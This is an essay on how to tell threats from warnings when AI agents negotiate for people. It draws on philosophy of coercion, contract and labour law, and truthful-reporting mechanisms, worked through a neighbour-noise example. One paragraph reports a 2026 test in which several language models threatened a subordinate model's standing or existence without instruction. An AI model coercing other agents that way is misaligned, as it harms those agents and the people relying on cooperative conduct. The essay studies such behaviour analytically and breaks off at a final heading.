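# Who Predicts What an AI Agent Would Have Done Anyway: Proposer, Recipient or Arbiter

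## What has to be predicted before a proposal counts as a threat

A coercive threat is a proposal of the form "do this, or I will do that", where the second half would leave the recipient worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers and lawyers call what would otherwise have happened the baseline. Most of the difficulty is in establishing this baseline, because nobody can observe it once the proposer has spoken. The same proposal can be a threat, an offer or a warning depending on the baseline.

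AI agents that negotiate for people add the practical question of who should work out the baseline. When one person's agent says "pay, or I will do this", somebody has to predict what that agent would have done had it been unable to make the proposal. The agent itself, the recipient's agent or a neutral party could make the prediction. Few authors have written about the question in this form. Most of the relevant material comes from the philosophy and law of coercion, economics, game theory and experiments on language models, and much of it concerns people, firms and governments.

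### Personal agents and the price of quiet

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes a society in which everyone has a personal AI advocate. (Krier works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict through a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier claims that agents would make it so. A delivery truck's agent would see what the residents of a street charge for diesel fumes, then pay or choose another route.

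Krier expects some residents to block agreements by demanding absurd prices, so he proposes bargaining clubs in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept. He also keeps the courts as a neutral arbiter that enforces agreements. But an agent that can sell a promise of quiet can also threaten to make noise unless it is paid, and it can threaten a hundred neighbours for almost nothing. Krier's remedies for hold-outs, which deal with people who overstate a loss, do not deal with people who invent a harm in order to sell relief from it.

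Suppose Ana runs a workshop next to Ben's house, and local rules allow her to work at night. Her agent tells Ben's delegate, the AI agent that negotiates and decides for him: "Pay 400 a month or we run the workshop at night." Night noise would cost Ben 1,000 a month. If Ana's order book is full, night work earns her 300 and she would run the machines anyway. If it is empty, night work loses her 50 and she would leave them off. Only her agent knows whether the book is full. Outsiders put the chance at 0.3.

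| Monthly outcome | Ana, full book | Ana, empty book | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet nights, no payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben pays 400, quiet nights | 400 | 400 | −400 |
| Night work, no payment | 300 | −50 | −1,000 |

The message is the same in both cases, and so is Ben's column.

### Threats, offers and warnings

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. A warning gives notice of something bad that is coming anyway. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, turns the difference between threats and offers into a comparison of four values: how good complying and refusing are for the recipient once the proposer has spoken, and how good each would have been had the proposer said nothing. An offer improves one of the two options and leaves the other where it was. A threat worsens one and leaves the other where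 it was. (Stevens has a third category, the "throffer", for proposals that do both.)

In Ben's case, suppose first that the order book is full. If he refuses, he gets night noise and loses 1,000, as he would have if Ana's agent had kept silent. If he pays, he loses 400 and sleeps, whereas without the proposal a payment of 400 would have bought him nothing. The proposal improves one option and leaves the other unchanged, so it is an offer, and the notice of night work that comes with it is a warning. Now suppose the book is empty. Paying costs Ben 400, as it would have anyway, but refusing now leaves him with −1,000 instead of 0, so the proposal is a threat.

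Some theories do without a baseline. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson observes that most concentrated philosophical work since 1969 explains coercion by the change in the recipient's situation, and typically posits a baseline to measure that change. His own account relies instead on differences of power. Joel Feinberg's relies on how harmful the recipient finds the alternatives and how much pressure they feel. A rule based on either account would not require a prediction, but it would have trouble distinguishing a case with a full order book from one with an empty order book, since the power and the pressure are the same in both.

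### Nozick's two baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set this agenda. Kiener still ranks it as the most important modern contribution in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nozick measured a proposal against the expected course of events, using "expected" to mean both what one would predict and what morality requires. The two usually agree. For example, one neither predicts nor morally expects that people will be shot for keeping their wallets, so the robber's "your money or your life" is a threat in either sense.

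The predicted course of events and the morally expected one differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unconnected with anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the predicted course of events, in which the beating was coming anyway, but a threat compared with the morally expected course, in which the owner would neither beat the slave nor own him. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

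The preference rule can also make the predicted course the baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a supplier who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 announces that today he will hand them over only if the addict beats somebody up. The morally required course is no sale, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so that predicted course becomes the baseline and the proposal is a threat. If a stranger makes the same proposal after the police have arrested the usual supplier, it is an offer, because no sale was expected.

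Critics have disputed both halves of this. Stevens thinks the slave owner makes only an offer, though a coercive one, because in his view coercion does not require a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, wants a morally neutral baseline throughout. He argues that coercion is wrong on its face because it undermines freedom, and that a definition that already contains a wrong cannot explain why coercion is wrong. If people had to decide who was in the right before they could tell whether anyone had been coerced, a finding of coercion would add nothing to that decision.

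Zimmerman also argues that the normal course of events is only one of several neutral baselines, and often a poor one. We can see that a highwayman is threatening his victim without knowing how he has treated that victim in the past. The relevant baseline is how things would have gone without the proposal. For Ana and Ben, that is what the workshop would otherwise do this month, and a record of past quiet nights is evidence about it.

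### What would have happened if no threat had been possible

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge bases a test on that counterfactual. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened in a world where no threat could be made. If the act would still have happened in that world, he calls the message an uncontrived warning. Ana's message is an uncontrived warning if her book is full and a contrived threat if it is empty.

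Neither wording nor motive is decisive under this test, although the lack of any reason to do the act is strong evidence that it would not have happened. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick's essay, describes an employer who would prefer to close the firm if the union wins a vote, and who truthfully says so in order to influence the vote. The handout marks the case as disputed because the announcement has a deterrent motive even though the closure does not. For Elhauge it is a warning, because the employer would have closed the firm after a union win with or without the announcement.

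The test also applies to probabilities. Suppose next month's orders haven't arrived yet, and Ana's own agent puts the chance of a full order book at 0.3. Saying "we run at night" without qualification is then contrived, because it overstates how likely night running would have been. Saying "there is a three in ten chance that we run at night" would be a warning.

AI models do send messages of this kind without being told to. In a 2026 test, researchers gave six language models an office task that depended on a subordinate model called Atlas, which politely refused to do its part. When the tested model was cast as a peer, the four models from developers other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's standing or existence in 89 of 120 conversations. In a later repeat of the test, Anthropic's two models did so in one of 60. In versions that hid the scale of pressure from the models, casting the four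 non-Anthropic models as managers raised the count from 109 to 166 of 240. A plain instruction not to coerce reduced it to zero.

The researchers scored how hard the models pressed, not the baseline. In their scenario, Atlas faced decommissioning if it failed to deliver, so a manager that told Atlas this may have been giving an accurate warning, but one that proposed to cause some further harm probably was not. The researchers also did not examine whether any model would have carried out its threat. The results are good evidence that models use threatening language, but they don't show how many of the threats were contrived.

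### Why the difference matters

Elhauge argues for his test with a short proof about changes to an existing contract. There are three possible outcomes: the parties carry on as before, they agree to the change, or the proposer carries out the threatened act. The recipient prefers carrying on to the change, and the change to the threatened act. The proposer likes the change best. A contrived threat differs from an uncontrived warning only in how the proposer ranks the other two outcomes.

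Suppose the proposer would rather do the act than carry on as before. If a rule blocks the proposal by refusing to enforce any resulting deal, the proposer does the act. Both sides are then worse off, because they preferred the deal to the act. When Ana has a full order book, the rule therefore leaves her running her machines into the night. She earns 300 instead of 400, and Ben loses 1,000 instead of 400.

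Suppose instead that the proposer would rather carry on as before. Then the rule leaves the recipient better off, because without the threat nothing changes. When the order book is empty, Ben keeps his quiet nights and his 400. Elhauge adds that no worthwhile change needs the threat, because if a change is worth more to the proposer than it costs the recipient, the proposer can pay a bonus for it. A contrived threat does even more harm when it fails. If Ben refuses and Ana carries it out, she loses 50 and he loses 1,000 through an act that neither of them wanted.

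Elhauge also claims that a ban on contrived threats serves both parties when they look ahead, because a company that fears such threats will pay less for the contract or refuse to sign it. This argument applies only loosely to neighbours. Ana and Ben have no contract whose price could adjust, and Ana with an empty book would gain 400 if the rules allowed such a threat. She would only have to fear similar treatment from others. However, Elhauge extends the test to new agreements between private parties, and he allows that protecting the recipient may be reason enough. That narrower argument applies directly to Ben.

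Elhauge says that the size of the demand can also make a threat partly contrived, when the proposer would have done the act if offered nothing but would have settled for less than the demand. With a full book, Ana would give up night work for anything over 300, but her agent asks for 400. On the strict version of Elhauge's rule, under which the deal should not exceed the minimum that would have sufficed, the last 100 is contrived. Yet he treats a demand for $100 from fishermen with a rival offer of $90 as a plain warning, so he does not seem to apply the strict version everywhere. It seems better to predict separately whether the workshop would have run at night, which settles whether there was anything to sell, and the least Ana would have taken to stop it.

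### Three moments, three predictions

"What would have happened anyway?" is easy to confuse with two neighbouring questions, and the confusion is not harmless, because the answers differ.

One baseline is what was expected just before the threat, which Nozick used in parts of his essay. Elhauge objects that nearly everyone who hears a threat to break a contract had expected the other side to perform, so a rule based on the victim's expectations would condemn every such message, including honest notice of bad news. Ben has slept well so far and expects to keep doing so, which makes the message look like a threat even when the order book is full. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling used another pre-threat baseline, which is whether the act was in the proposer's interest immediately before the message. It gives the same answers as Elhauge's baseline for Ana, but not for a proposer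 that has committed itself beforehand.

The other is whether the threat is credible, meaning that the proposer would now carry it out if refused. Two legal scholars, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, would enforce any contract change that a credible threat brought about. Elhauge replies that making a threat can make the proposer more likely to carry it out. A supplier who stops deliveries one day at a time loses a little each day, but the customer loses more, and each day's refusal makes the customer seem closer to giving in. Some people would lose face by backing down, and others carry out a threat at a loss so that the next victim believes them. If Ana's agent is negotiating with four more neighbours at 400 each, losing 50 on a month of night work is a small loss compared with what it could gain by convincing them that it carries out its threats.

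| Question | Full book | Empty book |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ben expect night work before the message? | No | No |
| Would Ana have run at night if no threat had been possible? | Yes | No |
| Will she run at night if Ben refuses? | Yes | Perhaps, to be believed next time |

To decide whether to pay, Ben's delegate needs to know how credible the threat is. If it predicts that refusal leads to noise only when the book is full, Ben loses 300 on average by refusing (0.3 × 1,000), and he should refuse. If it predicts that Ana's agent always does what it says, he loses 1,000 by refusing, and he should pay. A rule against coercion cannot rest on credibility, because, as Elhauge explains, a threat that is credible only because of the reputation it builds is credible only if the resulting deals are enforceable. Whether the threat is credible then depends on whether the court enforces those deals, so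 either decision by the court would pass a credibility test. The no-threat baseline avoids this circularity, and "baseline" refers to it from here on.

### Whether morality belongs in the baseline

Elhauge leaves out Nozick's moral element. He complains that Nozick never says what is "morally required", but his main argument concerns consequences. The moral baseline changes the verdict only for uncontrived warnings, where the act would have happened anyway. Suppose one thinks it wrong to run loud machines at night beside a sleeping neighbour. Ben prefers the morally expected course, so on Nozick's account the message is a threat even if a full order book means the machines would have run anyway. Blocking the message on that ground doesn't stop the noise, which was the moral complaint. Elhauge says that if the act is wrong and the law does too little to deter it, the remedy is a heavier penalty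 on the act.

This seems right as guidance for a rule about agents' deals, but it applies to fewer cases than it may appear to. Elhauge sets aside acts that are already illegal, since the law can condemn a threat to commit them without any prediction. In any decent legal order, that would include the slave owner's acts. Part of the moral judgment is therefore made earlier, when somebody decides what Ana may do. Krier makes the related point that bargaining needs an agreed default, either a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that choosing between them is a constitutional decision. The prediction is needed only because Ana is free to work at night or not. If Ben had a right to quiet nights, her order book would not matter.

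The argument also does not show that Nozick was wrong about the meaning of "coercion". Kiener reports that many theorists include illegitimacy in their definition of coercion to explain why coerced consent is not binding. Someone can agree with them that Ana behaves badly in both cases and still want a rule that lets Ben pay for quiet so he can sleep when the machines would otherwise run.

### Offers of help

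Whether a proposal to help counts as a threat also depends on what the proposer would have done anyway. The teaching handout uses Nozick's example of a drowning man whose rescuer names a price. If people normally rescue the drowning, the rescuer is threatening to withhold help the man could have counted on; otherwise, the rescuer is making an offer. For an AI agent, we have to predict whether it would have helped without asking for anything in return.

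Suppose Ben's power fails and Ana's agent proposes to lend him her spare generator for 200. If Ana would have left it in the shed had she been unable to charge, the proposal gives Ben a new option. But if she would have lent it free, her agent is charging him for something he would have received anyway. Elhauge treats withheld government benefits the same way, and on his reading the US Supreme Court did too when it let Congress attach conditions to new Medicaid money but not to money the states would have received anyway.

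The verdict is harder to accept here than in the noise case, because people often charge for things they might have given away, and few would call that coercion. Daniel Lyons, whose test Zimmerman quotes, also requires that the recipient be reluctant, with good reason, to pay the price. The recipient must also know either that he has a right to the thing on easier terms or that the other party would have provided it on easier terms if the chance to trade had not come up. Elhauge requires that refusal leave the recipient significantly worse off. Adding either requirement excludes most charges for small favours. It is still necessary to predict what the other party would have done otherwise, which may well be harder when that depends on kindness than when it depends on an order book.

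### Who could make the prediction

Elhauge's proof assumes that whoever applies the rule can tell a contrived threat from an uncontrived warning. He defends the requirement of significant harm partly because courts will sometimes get this wrong. The example of Ana and Ben shows how much Ben loses when a rule can't distinguish the two. If the rule allows every such message and Ben always pays, he loses 400 a month. If it blocks them all, he loses 1,000 in the three months out of ten when the book is full, or 300 a month on average. A rule that blocked only the contrived threats would cost him 120 a month. Blocking all the messages is better for Ben than allowing them all, but it leaves the two of them worse off together by 210 a month, because the machines run in the months when he would have paid to stop them.

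Three parties could predict what Ana's agent would have done anyway. Ana's agent could state this baseline itself, since only it has seen the order book. Ben's delegate could make the prediction, since Ben bears the loss and has no reason to flatter Ana. Or an arbiter (a court, tribunal or AI system that belongs to neither side) could hear them both and rule.

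## The case for letting the proposing agent state its own baseline

Ana's agent is the natural first choice, since the prediction concerns its own plans. It can read the order book, and it knows what Ana wants done if there is no deal. Anyone else would have to infer both, often from past conduct, which can mislead. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in programmes that pay electricity customers to use less when power is scarce. To measure a cut, the operator has to know how much the customer would have used otherwise, and it commonly takes an average over similar past days. If a household is away on holiday, the operator pays it for a cut it would have made anyway, because the average does not reflect the absence that the household knew about.

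A self-reported baseline is also cheap to obtain. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, point out that statistical models of a customer's consumption need a long history, and that control groups need extra customers and meters. Self-reporting avoids both requirements. They expect household energy software to estimate the baseline and report it for its owner, much as Ana's agent would. The saving matters when the dispute is over 400 a month, because a hearing could easily cost more than the disputed payment.

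Letting Ana's agent state the baseline also keeps her business private. Her order book shows who her customers are, what they pay and how much spare capacity she has. Ben only needs to know whether she would have worked at night, and her agent can tell him that in one sentence.

Finally, a recorded statement commits its author to a version of events that someone can later test. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), one of the cases Elhauge uses to support his test, fishermen signed on in San Francisco for $50 plus 2 cents a salmon. Once in Alaska, they threatened to stop work unless the $50 became $100. They said their nets were defective. The trial court found otherwise, and the appeals court refused to enforce the raise. The stated reason gave the company something specific to disprove. (Some scholars think the nets really were bad, so courts can also reject a true reason.)

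This case assumes that the agent can predict its own behavior, which experiments can test. It also assumes, with less justification, that the agent will report its prediction honestly.

### What an unpunished statement is worth

If Ben pays whenever Ana's agent says the book is full, Ana gains 400 in a month when the book is empty and 100 in a month when it is full. Her agent therefore has a reason to say "full" every month.

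Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk because it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it can still be informative. In their example, a firm wants to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her word. She would have to back it with something that lowers her own payoff. Ana's situation is like this second case.

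Ben's delegate should therefore still put the chance of a full book at 0.3 after hearing the statement. If it expects noise only when the book is full, it does better to refuse at those odds, so even when Ana is honest, she cannot get a deal that would have suited them both. A rule of always accepting the statement would have the opposite fault, because every message would pass as a warning.

In intermediate cases, the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then reveals roughly where the truth lies, by reporting a range instead of an exact value. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Sally wants to seem somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't do. The more she wants to exaggerate, the less her words can convey. Ana's agent has no such reason to hold back when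 it says that the book is full, because Ana never suffers from being believed. It may have some reason to hold back on the price, because Ben will give up on buying quiet if it claims that night work is worth more than 1,000 to her. Ben might therefore learn something from the agent about the least Ana would take, but not about whether she had anything to sell.

Charging for the statement doesn't help. A fee of 150 would deter Ana from making it when she is honest, because a deal is then worth only 100 to her, but when she is lying she would still be 250 ahead after paying the fee.

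Keeping a log of statements does somewhat better because it catches careless liars. If months are independent, the chance of twelve full books in a row is less than one in a million, so an agent that claims a full book every month will eventually be caught. But the log doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the rule is changed to allow only four such claims a year. Ana does best to save them for months when the book is empty, when each is worth 400, and to run the machines when it is full.

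Self-report would work well if agents told the truth even against their owners' interests, and developers might build such agents. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and cite bargaining experiments in which people with private information did better than the theory allows. But Ana chooses her agent, and if Ben pays whenever he hears that the book is full, an agent that is willing to lie earns her 280 a month more on average than one that isn't (0.7 × 400). Relying on every owner to turn that down would be unwise.

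### Employers who predict that the plant will close

American labour law has dealt with self-reported baselines for decades. Before a union vote, an employer may tell workers that the plant will close if the union wins, and the employer knows far better than they do whether that is true. The law lets employers argue against unions but forbids threats of reprisal, so somebody has to decide whether such a statement is a prediction or a threat.

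The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969). One of the employers, Sinclair, had told its workers that its finances were precarious, that the "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike, that a strike would probably close the plant, and that the workers would have trouble finding other jobs. The National Labor Relations Board, which polices union elections, found that this was a threat, and the Court agreed. Sinclair had no support for assuming there would be a strike, because the union had not yet made any demands. It had also cited other plant closures in the area as evidence, but admitted that it had no basis for blaming unions for them.

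Under the rule, an employer can either describe probable consequences beyond its control, provided that it relies on objective facts, or announce that it has already decided to close the plant if the workers unionise. If it implies that it might act on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity and "known only to him", the statement is a threat. The Court rejected sincerity as a defence, agreeing with the lower court that even an honest belief that the plant will close is not a statement of fact unless the closure can be proved.

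So the Court lets the employer make the prediction but requires facts to support it. A bare statement from Ana's agent would fail, because the order book is a reason known only to her. The statement would probably do better with the orders attached, but a strict reader could say that working at night is never beyond Ana's control, because she chooses to do it even when the book is full. She could instead show that she had put night shifts on the rota before her agent wrote to Ben. But if she had arranged the shifts only to support the demand, Elhauge would still call the threat contrived.

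The rule is also stricter than Elhauge's. If an employer would have closed anyway, Elhauge counts its message as a warning however poor its evidence, while the Court would treat the same message as a threat. Suppose Ana's order book really is full, but the orders are phone calls from regular customers and she has nothing on paper. Blocking her proposal would then leave Ben with the noise. The Court was strict because workers depend on their employer and tend to pick up hints that a more disinterested listener would dismiss, a reason that does not apply to Ben.

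There is still a good argument for putting the burden on the proposer. When Sinclair complained that the line between predictions and threats was too vague, the Court answered that an employer controls the relationship and "therefore knows it best", and can at least avoid overstatements that it knows will mislead. Contract law takes a similar approach when it requires an "objectively demonstrable reason" for changing a deal. Ana knows the most, which is a reason to ask her first, but it also means she can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else.

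### Electricity customers who report their own baselines

The mechanism in the 2017 paper by Muthirayan and colleagues is a more ambitious reply, because it aims to make the report itself truthful. Customers in these programmes have an obvious reason to exaggerate what they would have used, and some have done so. The authors' simplest version works as follows:

1. Each customer reports how much electricity it would use if nobody asked it to cut back.
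2. The company running the programme picks customers at random until their reports add up to the cut it needs.
3. It pays each customer it picked for every kilowatt-hour used below the report.
4. It fines each customer it did not pick for every kilowatt-hour used below the report.

Nobody asks the customers in the last group to cut back, so their actual use shows what they would have done anyway and can be used to check their reports. Customers have to report before they know which group they will be in.

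Suppose that a customer overstates its baseline by one kilowatt-hour. If the company picks that customer, the customer collects the reward for a cut it never made. If the company doesn't, the customer will either pay the fine or buy an extra kilowatt-hour it has no use for to make its report true, whichever is cheaper. Once the fine is at least as high as the retail price of electricity, the customer will waste the power, and raising the fine further has no effect.

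Write *a* for the chance that the company picks a customer, *r* for the reward and *p* for the retail price. Overstating by one unit gains *a* × *r* on average and costs (1 − *a*) × *p*. Truth-telling is therefore optimal if

*a* ≤ *p* / (*r* + *p*).

The full theorem also requires that the fine be at least *p* and that the reward be high enough to persuade even the customer who values electricity most to switch off. When all three conditions hold, customers report truthfully, those the company picks cut all the use they can spare, the rest carry on as normal, and nobody pays a fine. If *a* is above the limit, customers report the largest baseline they can.

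The paper's example uses typical figures for a Californian utility, with a retail price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and a top customer valuation of $1.30, which implies a reward of $1.15. The limit is then low, because the company can pick at most 0.15/1.30 of its customers, or about 11.5%. To cut consumption by 100 kilowatt-hours when each household can give up 5, it needs 20 households to respond and has to recruit about 173. That is affordable, since recruiting a household costs about $2 and those who are not picked lose nothing.

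The proof assumes that customers know exactly how much electricity they would use and that any more is worthless to them. In their 2019 paper, Muthirayan and colleagues let consumption vary with factors such as the weather and let the value of extra power fall gradually. Some exaggeration then remains however large the fine, but it approaches zero as the chance of being picked does. In their numerical example, it is only one to three thousandths of a kilowatt-hour. They also show that customers who overstate their baseline and are not picked will raise their consumption towards the baseline they reported.

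### A threat that makes its own prediction come true

The same design looks promising for Ana and Ben. Suppose an authority blocks 5% of proposals at random, so that no payment can change hands, and then watches what happens. If Ana's agent said she would work at night and the machines stay off, she pays a large fine. Honest proposers avoid the fine, since Ana will run the machines anyway if her book is full.

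But so can Ana with an empty book. Running them costs her 50, so that is the most a false statement can ever cost her when the authority blocks the proposal. If Ben pays whenever he is allowed to, her expected gain from lying is

0.95 × 400 − 0.05 × 50 = 377.5.

A fine of a million would make no difference, because she would never pay it. The authority can only change the share of proposals it blocks. Lying stops being worthwhile when that share reaches 400/450, or about 89%, because her losses on the blocked proposals, at 50 each, then equal her gains on the rest, at 400 each.

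This is the electricity formula with different numbers in it:

| | Electricity customer | Ana with an empty book |
|---|---|---|
| False report | "I would have used one more kilowatt-hour" | "We would have run at night" |
| Gain when the report pays off | $1.15 | 400 |
| Cost of making the report come true | $0.15 | 50 |
| Largest share of reports that can pay off | 11.5% | 11.1% |

The limits are almost the same, but their consequences differ greatly. An electricity company can work with a limit of 11.5% by recruiting more households, and the households it leaves out keep using power as they wish. The authority has only one workshop to work with, so when it blocks an honest proposal from Ana, the machines run and keep Ben awake.

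When the authority blocks just over 89% of proposals, Ana tells the truth and makes the proposal only when her book is full, so the proposals it blocks are honest ones. This removes almost all the benefit of truthful reports. Ben still loses an average of 280 a month, compared with 300 if the authority blocked everything and 120 if it could tell the two kinds of message apart.

If Ana lies, light checking leaves Ben worse off than no checking. When the authority blocks 5% of proposals, he pays 400 in 95 months out of 100 and hears the machines in the other five. He loses 430 a month on average, compared with 400 if nobody checked. In the months when the book is empty, the check causes the noise, because Ana runs the machines only to avoid the fine.

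This problem is less serious when the threat is expensive to carry out. If carrying out her false threat cost Ana 4,000 instead of 50, the authority would need to block only about 9% of proposals, and the mechanism would work reasonably well. It could therefore suit threats such as closing a business, which hurt the proposer badly. If carrying out the threat cost her only 5, the authority would need to block almost 99%. Random blocking is weakest against threats that cost the proposer little but harm the recipient a lot, which a cheap automated agent has the most reason to make. If a noisy month also persuaded another neighbour to pay 400, no amount of blocking would deter Ana.

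### What order records would change

The check fails because it tests whether the machines run, which Ana controls. She has much less control over whether customers have placed orders. Suppose the authority examines the order records behind 5% of proposals, chosen at random, and lets the rest through. If the records show a full order book, the deal goes ahead. If they don't, the authority cancels the deal and fines Ana. Running the machines no longer lets her avoid the fine, so its size now matters. A fine of 7,600 is enough to remove the gain from lying (0.05 × 7,600 = 0.95 × 400). All honest proposals go ahead, and Ben's average loss falls to 120.

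Orders dated before the message would be the most useful evidence, especially if customers had paid deposits. Material purchases and staff rotas would help, though Ana could arrange those herself. Even after a proposal was blocked, the authority could check what happened to the goods. The workshop probably had the orders if it ran all month and sold its output at a profit of 300, and probably did not if it ran at a loss and was left with unsold stock.

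Records would also reduce the need for audits. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. If Ana's records were like that, she would want to show them whenever the book was full, and Ben's delegate could infer from silence that the book was empty. The Supreme Court treats an employer that withholds its reasons in a similar way. The inference is weaker if honest proposers have other reasons to stay silent. Ana may have promised her customers confidentiality, or she may not want a neighbour to know her prices.

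None of this works if Ana can forge the records cheaply. If a friend will place sham orders for 50, making a false report look true costs 50 again, and the earlier calculation for that cost applies. The value of evidence depends on how much it would cost to fake, so a deposit from a stranger is much better than an entry in Ana's own software.

Checking records also takes time and exposes Ana's business to someone else, which reduces the advantages of self-report. She could limit the exposure by having an accountant confirm only that the book is full. Ben's delegate would then rely on the accountant's word rather than her agent's.

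## The case for letting the recipient's delegate make the prediction

Ben's delegate has to predict what Ana's agent will do, whether or not a rule assigns it that job. It has to give Ana's agent an answer, and it can't choose between paying and refusing without some idea of what would happen if it refused. A court ruling months later would come after Ben had already paid or lost sleep. Ben also bears the loss from a wrong prediction, so his side has a strong reason to predict carefully. He loses 400 if he pays for quiet he would have had anyway, and 600 if he turns down a deal that would have spared him the noise.

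The delegate doesn't have to trust anybody else's forecast. It can give Ana's statement the weight it deserves and add what it finds out, such as how many vans call at the workshop and what the other neighbours' agents have heard. It also knows how bad a month of night noise would be for Ben, which neither Ana nor a court can easily check. Elhauge defers to the recipient on this too. He would rather stop contrived threats than let a court decide whether someone who gave in was better off with the deal.

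### When paying is worth it

If *p* is the chance of a full book, refusing costs Ben 1,000 × *p* on average, provided that Ana would not carry out a threat made with an empty book. Paying costs him 400, so it makes sense only when *p* is above 0.4. At the outsiders' estimate of 0.3, refusing is cheaper, at an average of 300. The delegate needs only enough evidence to tell whether *p* is above or below 0.4.

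The demand itself can be evidence of whether the book is full. Ana earns 300 from night work when it is, so she would lose money by accepting 290 to stop. If the delegate knows roughly what a month of night shifts earns, it can infer from a demand that low that the book is empty.

If there is a chance *q* that Ana would carry out an empty-book threat, refusing costs 1,000 × (0.3 + 0.7*q*), which exceeds 400 once *q* is above one in seven. A fairly small doubt is therefore enough to make paying cheaper this month. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, set out the victim's choice between resisting and complying in much the same way. He argued that because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, the threatener's problem is to make it plausible enough, for example by binding themselves irrevocably or by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational.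 Elhauge likewise notes that a bluff can work on someone who is merely unsure, and that both sides lose if the victim mistakes a real threat for a bluff.

So far the delegate has only needed to know what Ana will do if it refuses. It also has to ask what she would have done anyway, because its response affects what people demand or offer in the months that follow. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make extortion possible, points out that giving in encourages others to try the same thing, so meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000. A successful bargain encourages people to offer more bargains. Ben's delegate therefore has its own reasons to distinguish a threat from a warning, even if no law requires it to.

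### A policy that makes threats unprofitable

A common view on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, is that an act is a threat if somebody does it because they expect the target to respond. On this view, the target should adopt a policy under which nobody gains from such acts, and let others know about it. Samin defends a version of this view in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. He agrees that people should pay their rent, because a landlord would evict non-payers to let the place to someone else. This is close to Elhauge's distinction, which Elhauge uses to advise courts rather than targets.

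The simplest such policy is never to give in to a threat. Samin describes a less drastic one, taken from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first offers only $4, keeping $6. If the second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer a fair split. The deal still goes through most of the time.

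The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose Ana's agent always carries out a threat that Ben refuses, at a cost of 50 when the book is empty. If his delegate pays with probability *a*, the threat earns her on average

400*a* − 50(1 − *a*).

This is no better than staying silent if *a* is at most 50/450, or about 11%. Ben's delegate should therefore pay slightly less than one time in nine. The limit is the same as for an authority that blocks proposals at random, because Ben now does the blocking himself. In Samin's version of the game of Chicken, where a crash is very damaging, the target can give in 97% of the time without encouraging threats. Ben can't give in that often, because carrying out her threat costs Ana so little.

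If Ana's agent drops its threats when Ben refuses, he has to be even stricter. She loses nothing by bluffing, so any chance of payment makes a bluff worth trying. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in.

One commenter on his post asks about a boulder rolling towards a car. Any driver would swerve, so agents that want something have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that drivers should swerve for natural boulders, but not for boulders that somebody set rolling to make them swerve. To follow this policy, a driver has to know why the boulder is rolling. Ben's delegate likewise has to predict why the machines would run before it can apply the policy.

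Another commenter objects that if Ben can announce that he will refuse whatever Ana does, Ana can equally set up her agent to carry out every threat whatever Ben has announced. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when each side can read the other's source code. It also mentions an argument that the better predictor may be at a disadvantage, because the other side can make commitments that the better predictor is able to verify. If Ben's delegate could see that Ana had irrevocably bound her agent to run the machines, it would have more reason to pay than a delegate that could not see this.

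### The cost of refusing honest warnings

A delegate that doesn't know which messages are honest and pays one time in nine will refuse eight out of nine honest warnings. Each refusal leaves Ana and Ben worse off by a combined 700, which is Ben's loss from the noise minus Ana's earnings.

The average monthly losses, once Ana knows the delegate's policy, are as follows:

| Delegate's policy | Loss to Ben | Joint loss |
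|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 400 | 0 |
| Never pay | 300 | 210 |
| Pay just under one time in nine | 280 | 187 |
| Pay only when the book is full | 120 | 0 |

Paying occasionally saves Ben only 20 a month compared with never paying. Perfect prediction would save him another 160 a month, so he should spend no more than that on finding out whether the book is full.

The policy is also hard to stick to. If it works, Ana's agent stops sending threats when the book is empty, so any message it still sends is a genuine warning. A delegate that realised this and considered only the current month would pay 400 to avoid losing 1,000. Once Ana noticed, her agent would start sending threats again. Ben's delegate therefore has to keep refusing warnings that it has good reason to believe, and Ben has to put up with the noise.

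### Giving threats a harmless target

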